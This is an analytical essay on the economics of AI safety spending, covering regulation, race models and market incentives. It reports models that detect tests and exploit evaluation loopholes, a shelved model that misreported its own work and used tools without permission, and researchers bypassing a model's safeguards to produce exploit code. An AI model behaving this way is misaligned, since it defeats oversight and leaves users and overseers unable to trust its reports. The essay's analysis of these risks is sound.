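But a general system can also do harm in many more ways, some by combining abilities. A model that knows chemistry and can order supplies is more dangerous than two separate models with one ability each. Ten abilities make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If testing a pair cost $10,000, testing them all would cost $450,000 for ten abilities and $49.5 million for a hundred, or 110 times as much for ten times the abilities. Instead of testing every pair, labs concentrate on the areas where the harm would be worst and use filters and monitoring to catch some of the rest, which replaces part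 of the fixed cost of testing with a cost per use.

Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models are now more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a lab could miss a dangerous ability before release.

A seller of narrow products also has the advantage of knowing its customers. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist and a poisoner might ask for help with such work in identical words. A firm that sells only to drug companies can check who is asking before it signs a contract. A lab with millions of anonymous users must judge who is asking mostly from the conversation, unless it builds a separate system for verifying professionals, as Anthropic has begun to do for the life sciences.

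### Safety in the break-even rule

The break-even rule has so far left these costs out. Let M be the safety cost that a firm pays once for a general system, and m the safety cost of each use it serves. The general system is then worthwhile when

**N > (F + M) × (1 + R)^t / (p × s × (c − a − m))**

The hypothetical $200 million system needed about 402 uses when its gains were five years away and investors required 15 percent a year. If safety costs $40 million once and another $1 million per use, that threshold rises to about 552. The fixed cost alone would raise it to 483, and the cost per use alone to 460.

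A $40 million cost at the start matters more than $1 million for each of several hundred uses. The firm pays the $40 million even if the project later fails. It pays the cost per use only if the system works, five years later, and its customers bear half of that cost through smaller savings. At 552 uses, the firm's expected share is worth about $34 million in today's money.

In the rule, lost sales lower the number of uses. If the threshold is 552 uses, a firm that expects 600 would go ahead, but it would not if its filters and policies ruled out a tenth of them and left 540.

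These figures make general systems look somewhat worse than they should because they include no safety costs for narrow systems. If each narrow system also needed $1 million of safety work, the two costs per use would cancel and the threshold would fall back to 483.

### A delay, a withdrawal and a lost customer

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

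The model also wrote better than its predecessors. A drafting tool with no access to other software could hardly have misused that software, but OpenAI builds one model for many kinds of work, so faults in one kind of work held back the others.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it is known to have lost about two to six weeks, plus any training it could not reuse. In the earlier example of a model with a six-month lead, launching a month late would have cost the lab about a seventh of its earnings if rivals had kept to their schedule. OpenAI probably lost a smaller share, because customers could keep paying for the previous model.

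Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and had to withdraw them on June 12, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to produce code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it was withdrawn.

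The direct loss from the suspension seems to have been small. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, though Fable 5 was on sale for only about three days of that quarter, and customers could still use its older models. The greater risk was to investors' confidence. Fortune (2026) suggested that investors might doubt Anthropic's ability to stay at the frontier if the government kept restricting its models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated during the suspension that in a bad case Anthropic would be worth about $627 billion after 90 days, and raised that estimate to about $720 billion when the suspension ended. Buyers valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in November, so later good news outweighed any lasting damage.

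The episode also left Anthropic with continuing burdens. A new filter blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of compute. It also said it would monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. Some of the burden may fall on customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their own users' nationality.

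Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It had a defence contract worth up to $200 million at the time. The federal government blacklisted the company in March 2026, and by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reported.

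The contract was worth little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. The dispute threatened much more revenue than that, because defence contractors also buy general models for ordinary office work, and a ban can affect those sales too. Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, told a federal court in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. He was giving evidence in Anthropic's own lawsuit. Revenue kept growing quickly, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. In its prospectus, Anthropic still warned of lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

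### Rules for general models and rules for narrow uses

Until recently, most of these costs were voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets separate duties for general models and for risky uses. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers only very large general models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) gives the accord's first dates and names six companies that have agreed to them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

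| Rules | Whom they cover | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Makers of general models | Technical documents, information for downstream firms, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | Began August 2, 2025 |
| EU, general models with "systemic risk" | Makers of general models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | All of the above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Began August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
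| EU, high-risk uses | Mainly suppliers of AI for purposes such as hiring, credit and exams | Risk management, records, human oversight, accuracy | Originally August 2, 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
| California, SB 53 | Makers of general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | Began January 1, 2026 |
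| White House accord | Companies that agree to it | An internal safety team, an outside auditor, internal controls | Team and auditor by December 31, 2026; minimum standards for controls by January 31, 2027 |

The compute thresholds apply only to general models. A weather model like GraphCast would not count as general-purpose under the European rules, however much compute went into it. A firm can therefore avoid these duties by building a narrow system, or a general one small enough to stay below the thresholds.

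Staying below a threshold is tempting only if compliance is expensive compared with training. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to reach the European threshold. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that costs about $35 million, and reaching California's threshold costs about $350 million. If compliance cost the hypothetical $40 million, it would more than double the cost of a model just over the European threshold, but add only about 12 percent to the cost of one just over California's. Real compliance may be much cheaper, especially for a lab that already tests its models.

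The high-risk rules work differently because they depend on what a system is used for. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants has the same duties whether it trained a small model for the purpose or adapted a general one. In the break-even rule, these duties add the same amount to the cost of a narrow system (c) and the cost of adapting a general system (a), so the difference between them doesn't change. Such rules may persuade a firm to stay out of hiring software, but they give it little reason to prefer one kind of system over the other.

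### Whom the rules favour

A fixed cost takes up a smaller share of revenue at a firm with more sales. Forty million dollars is about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, but more than the Chinese lab Z.ai took in during the first half of 2025. California's lawmakers reduced the disadvantage for smaller firms by reserving the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for the largest companies. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which would be a serious penalty for a lab of any size.

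Small firms can avoid most of the duties on makers of general models by adapting another developer's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general model takes on a model maker's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original. Harvey's training of Kimi K3 probably fell well below that threshold. The original developer must also give downstream firms the information they need to understand the model, so some of its safety spending lowers their costs.

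The written rules therefore push smaller companies towards narrow products, mostly ones that run on a large developer's general model. Complying with the rules costs too little to make a frontier lab give up general systems. Nobody has yet measured these effects, and companies' current strategies mostly predate the rules.

Sudden government orders are harder to plan for than written rules, and a large company is no better placed to avoid them. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market. It also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing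 System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. A lab cannot know in advance which ability will alarm officials or how long they will keep a model off sale, so it cannot budget for these orders as it can for an auditor. The risk falls almost entirely on the most capable general models, so their makers have a reason to keep selling older models and narrower products as well.

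## When competition lowers or raises spending on safety

Laws and government orders determine part of what a lab spends on safety. The lab chooses the rest, and it has to guess what its rivals will do. Models of this choice differ on whether competition makes firms more or less careful, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about who pays for an accident and whether a cautious firm loses its market.

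### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

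A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two firms with µ = 1 and e = 1 don't know their own capabilities and both choose a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.45. A firm that cuts its safety to 0.8 wins 59.5 percent of the time, which raises its expected payoff to 0.476. Its rival then does better by cutting too. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a firm's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.238. The race then ends in disaster half the time. If both firms had stayed completely safe, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5.

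With n firms, a small cut of ε in safety raises a firm's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the firm would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut costs it ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both lower safety. A higher µ raises it, because skill then counts for more than recklessness. If enmity in the two-firm example were 0.5 instead of 1, both firms would choose complete safety.

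Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about one another. The table shows the results of their formulas when µ is 2.

| Firms | Enmity (e) | Risk if no firm knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
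| 5 | 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

A firm that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second firm, so closer races are more dangerous.

Adding rivals sometimes lowers the risk. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each firm knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two firms and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak firms take risks in that case, and five firms are seldom all weak.

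### How far general systems resemble the race

The AI market does not yet look like a race with a single prize. Anthropic and OpenAI each sell at least $10 billion worth of AI a quarter, and companies have survived falling behind for a few months. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in a quarter when its models compared poorly with its rivals'.

The assumption may fit general systems better in future. A lab can use a general model to help build the next one, so a small lead could grow, whereas a contract review program doesn't help its maker build the next version. A sufficiently capable general system could also dominate many markets at once. Some narrow markets do end up with one dominant seller, as web search did, but the losing firms can still sell other products.

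General systems also fit the race better than narrow products do because of the harm they could do. In the race, a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, including the firms that were careful. But if one company's software misses a dangerous clause in a contract, that company loses customers to a more careful rival, so competition gives firms a reason to spend on safety.

### When buyers pay for fewer accidents

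Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this second kind of harm. One provider sells a language model to several competing downstream firms. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents in lost reputation or fines, and the provider bears none of it directly. They act in this order:

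1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples used. If the provider uses n examples and a firm adds k of its own, the firm's cost per unit is

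a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here b is the part of the accident cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces it. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general examples suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own examples do.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. That makes safety worth more to each firm than to the industry, since a sale that moves from one firm to another adds nothing to their combined profit. With five firms selling fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, cutting costs is worth 2.3 times as much to one firm as to the industry. Each firm then aims for about 53 percent more safety training than would maximise the firms' joint profit.

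Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer. With the same numbers, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17 percent, because each sells less and gains less from any improvement. Tsoy makes a different comparison, showing that competing firms spend more than they would if they planned together.

The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose extra safety training would cost it $8 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. The training is worth doing, but the provider has to pay for it before negotiating fees. If higher fees capture half of each agency's saving, the provider recovers only $5 million, so it won't do the training. The agencies would still gain if they contributed $9 million between them, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for the others' savings. General research has much the same spillover.

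In Tsoy's model, the agencies have a target for total training and add whatever the provider leaves out, so their customers may end up with equally safe products at a higher cost. The provider spends more as it serves more firms, since one round of training helps them all. If it serves enough firms, they may add nothing. This favours general systems, as long as the provider's training suits the work those firms do.

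Tsoy suggests that having several providers would lower fees but leave safety spending about the same, provided customers find it costly to switch. But a provider in his model never loses its place at the frontier by training more carefully, so he does not test the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe. He also explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. His formula describes frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer with more training, which a firm survives and can therefore learn from.

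### Rules that help and rules that backfire

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety spending as long as the firms and the provider stay in the market. Firms do more if the standard is higher than what they already do, and otherwise nothing changes. However, a very strict standard could make firms give up AI or drive the provider out.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model one provider and one downstream firm, and find that a weak rule imposed only on the downstream firm can make the final product less safe. In a made-up example, the provider and the firm would together bring a product to a safety level of 7 without any rule, but a regulator requires the firm to reach 6. The provider knows that the firm must reach 6, so it may stop contributing. If it does, the firm does just enough to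 comply, and the product ends up at 6.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of safety costs and to their model's lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The firms in Tsoy's model already want safety because accidents cost them money, so they would not stop at a safety level of 6 if 7 were more profitable. A firm whose product harms strangers, for example by helping a thief write convincing emails, has much less reason to go beyond the rule, so the backfiring result seems more plausible in that case. Laufer and colleagues find that strong enough rules for both provider and firm avoid the problem, which partly supports the European approach of giving duties to both.

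Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. New liability usually raises safety spending, but it can lower it if training cannot prevent most of the accidents, because everyone then earns less from each sale.

### What one firm's promise to pause can achieve

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

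The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before having to pause under it.

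The race model can be used to examine this argument. Suppose again that µ = 1 and e = 1, and that no firm knows any capability. One firm then promises complete safety, and its rivals believe the promise and adjust.

| Firms in the race | Risk of disaster without the promise | Risk with one firm's promise | That firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 12 percent | 33 percent |
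| 3 | 67 percent | 50 percent | 4 percent |
| 5 | 80 percent | 75 percent | 0.02 percent |

With two firms, the promise works well. The rival no longer needs to cut corners to stay ahead, so it raises its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. Even the firm that made the promise benefits, as its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. With five firms, the other four hardly change their behaviour because they are still racing one another, and the firm that made the promise almost never wins.

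Anthropic is right that its promise alone might achieve little, because it has more than one serious rival. But the promise does not increase the risk in any of these cases. It would do so only if a careful lab does a lot of good by staying at the frontier, through its research or its influence on other companies. That may be true, but a company that wants to keep selling its best models also has a strong commercial reason to believe it.

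Anthropic (2026) gives two further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Some of the protections planned for later models may also be impossible for one company to build. For example, a RAND study concluded that security against the most capable state hackers would probably need help from governments.

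The same announcement contains the best evidence that the old policy was useful. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop its weapons filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, though they may have had other reasons. But writing a policy costs a company much less than pausing, so rivals who copied the policy might not have copied a pause.

The remaining promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong protections, it promises to delay until it matches them. It makes no promise to delay if a close competitor has weak protections, which is the most dangerous case in the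 race model. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best.

### Slowing down together

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five conditions that help competitors cooperate. Firms are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another to do so, gain more if everyone does, and lose more if nobody does. It also helps if a firm that cooperates alone doesn't lose too much and a firm that cheats doesn't gain too much.

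Inspection could improve several of these conditions at once, since a lab that can see its rivals slowing down has less to fear if it slows down too. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company's proposal would let labs verify that rivals had slowed down, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret".

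This can be consistent with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because that finding concerns what firms know about one another's capabilities while they are still racing. An inspector instead tells them whether they are keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. An inspector might do best to confirm that a lab has slowed down without revealing how good its unreleased models are.

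Many people inside the labs want such an agreement. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their shared view that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk starting one alone.

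In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should slow down now. He blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from a rule that keeps everyone in place. But self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta's chief scientist also signed the July statement, even though Meta was behind.

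Anthropic has not offered to slow down by itself. Mowshowitz concludes from its share filing that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A spokesperson asked for a "lawful, verifiable" way for companies to pace their releases together, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Competitors that agree to hold back products may break competition law unless a government approves the agreement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November, which include testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

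Critics think Anthropic's conduct contradicts these proposals. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, a day before the shares began to trade, accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". It also says that Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signatories as a rare coalition. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), they include safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

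The charge of racing is hard to dispute, since Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to improve AI. The word "quietly" is less fair, because the company published the February change with a long explanation. By then, Anthropic had already publicly defended its conduct by arguing that a careful company does more good at the frontier than outside it, and that only a common rule can slow everyone down. The signatories reject the first claim, and the race model cannot settle it because its firms differ only in luck and in the safety level they choose.

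### What business customers have paid for

Amodei also hopes that companies will compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". For that to work, customers must prefer safer suppliers, and "safer" can mean at least three things to them: the model makes few mistakes in their work, it keeps their data confidential, or it poses little catastrophic risk, meaning that it is unlikely to help someone make a weapon or to escape human control. Most of the benefit of lower catastrophic risk goes to people who never bought the model.

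Customers clearly care about reliability and privacy. Fable 5's filters and the rule that let Anthropic keep customers' data put some of them off. But that rule existed to catch misuse, so the demand for privacy worked against a rule that protected everyone else. There is little comparable evidence of businesses choosing a supplier because it lowers catastrophic risk.

A safeguard that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand is worth $100 million to society. A customer who would bear a millionth of the loss should pay only $100 for it, and 10,000 such customers would pay $1 million in total. A lab that spent more than $1 million on the safeguard would have to find the extra money elsewhere or persuade a government to make its rivals spend as much.

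Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Customers have a reason to pay for fewer errors in their own work, so the market may correct part of that imbalance without any rule. It will do less for other victims of current systems, such as people whose records a criminal steals with a chatbot's help.

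OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim, since a firm in a pure race would have released the model anyway. But paying customers would have noticed the model's faults, such as misreporting its own work. OpenAI's decision therefore shows that a frontier lab will accept a short delay to fix such faults. It is much weaker evidence that a lab would delay a release over a danger its customers would never see.
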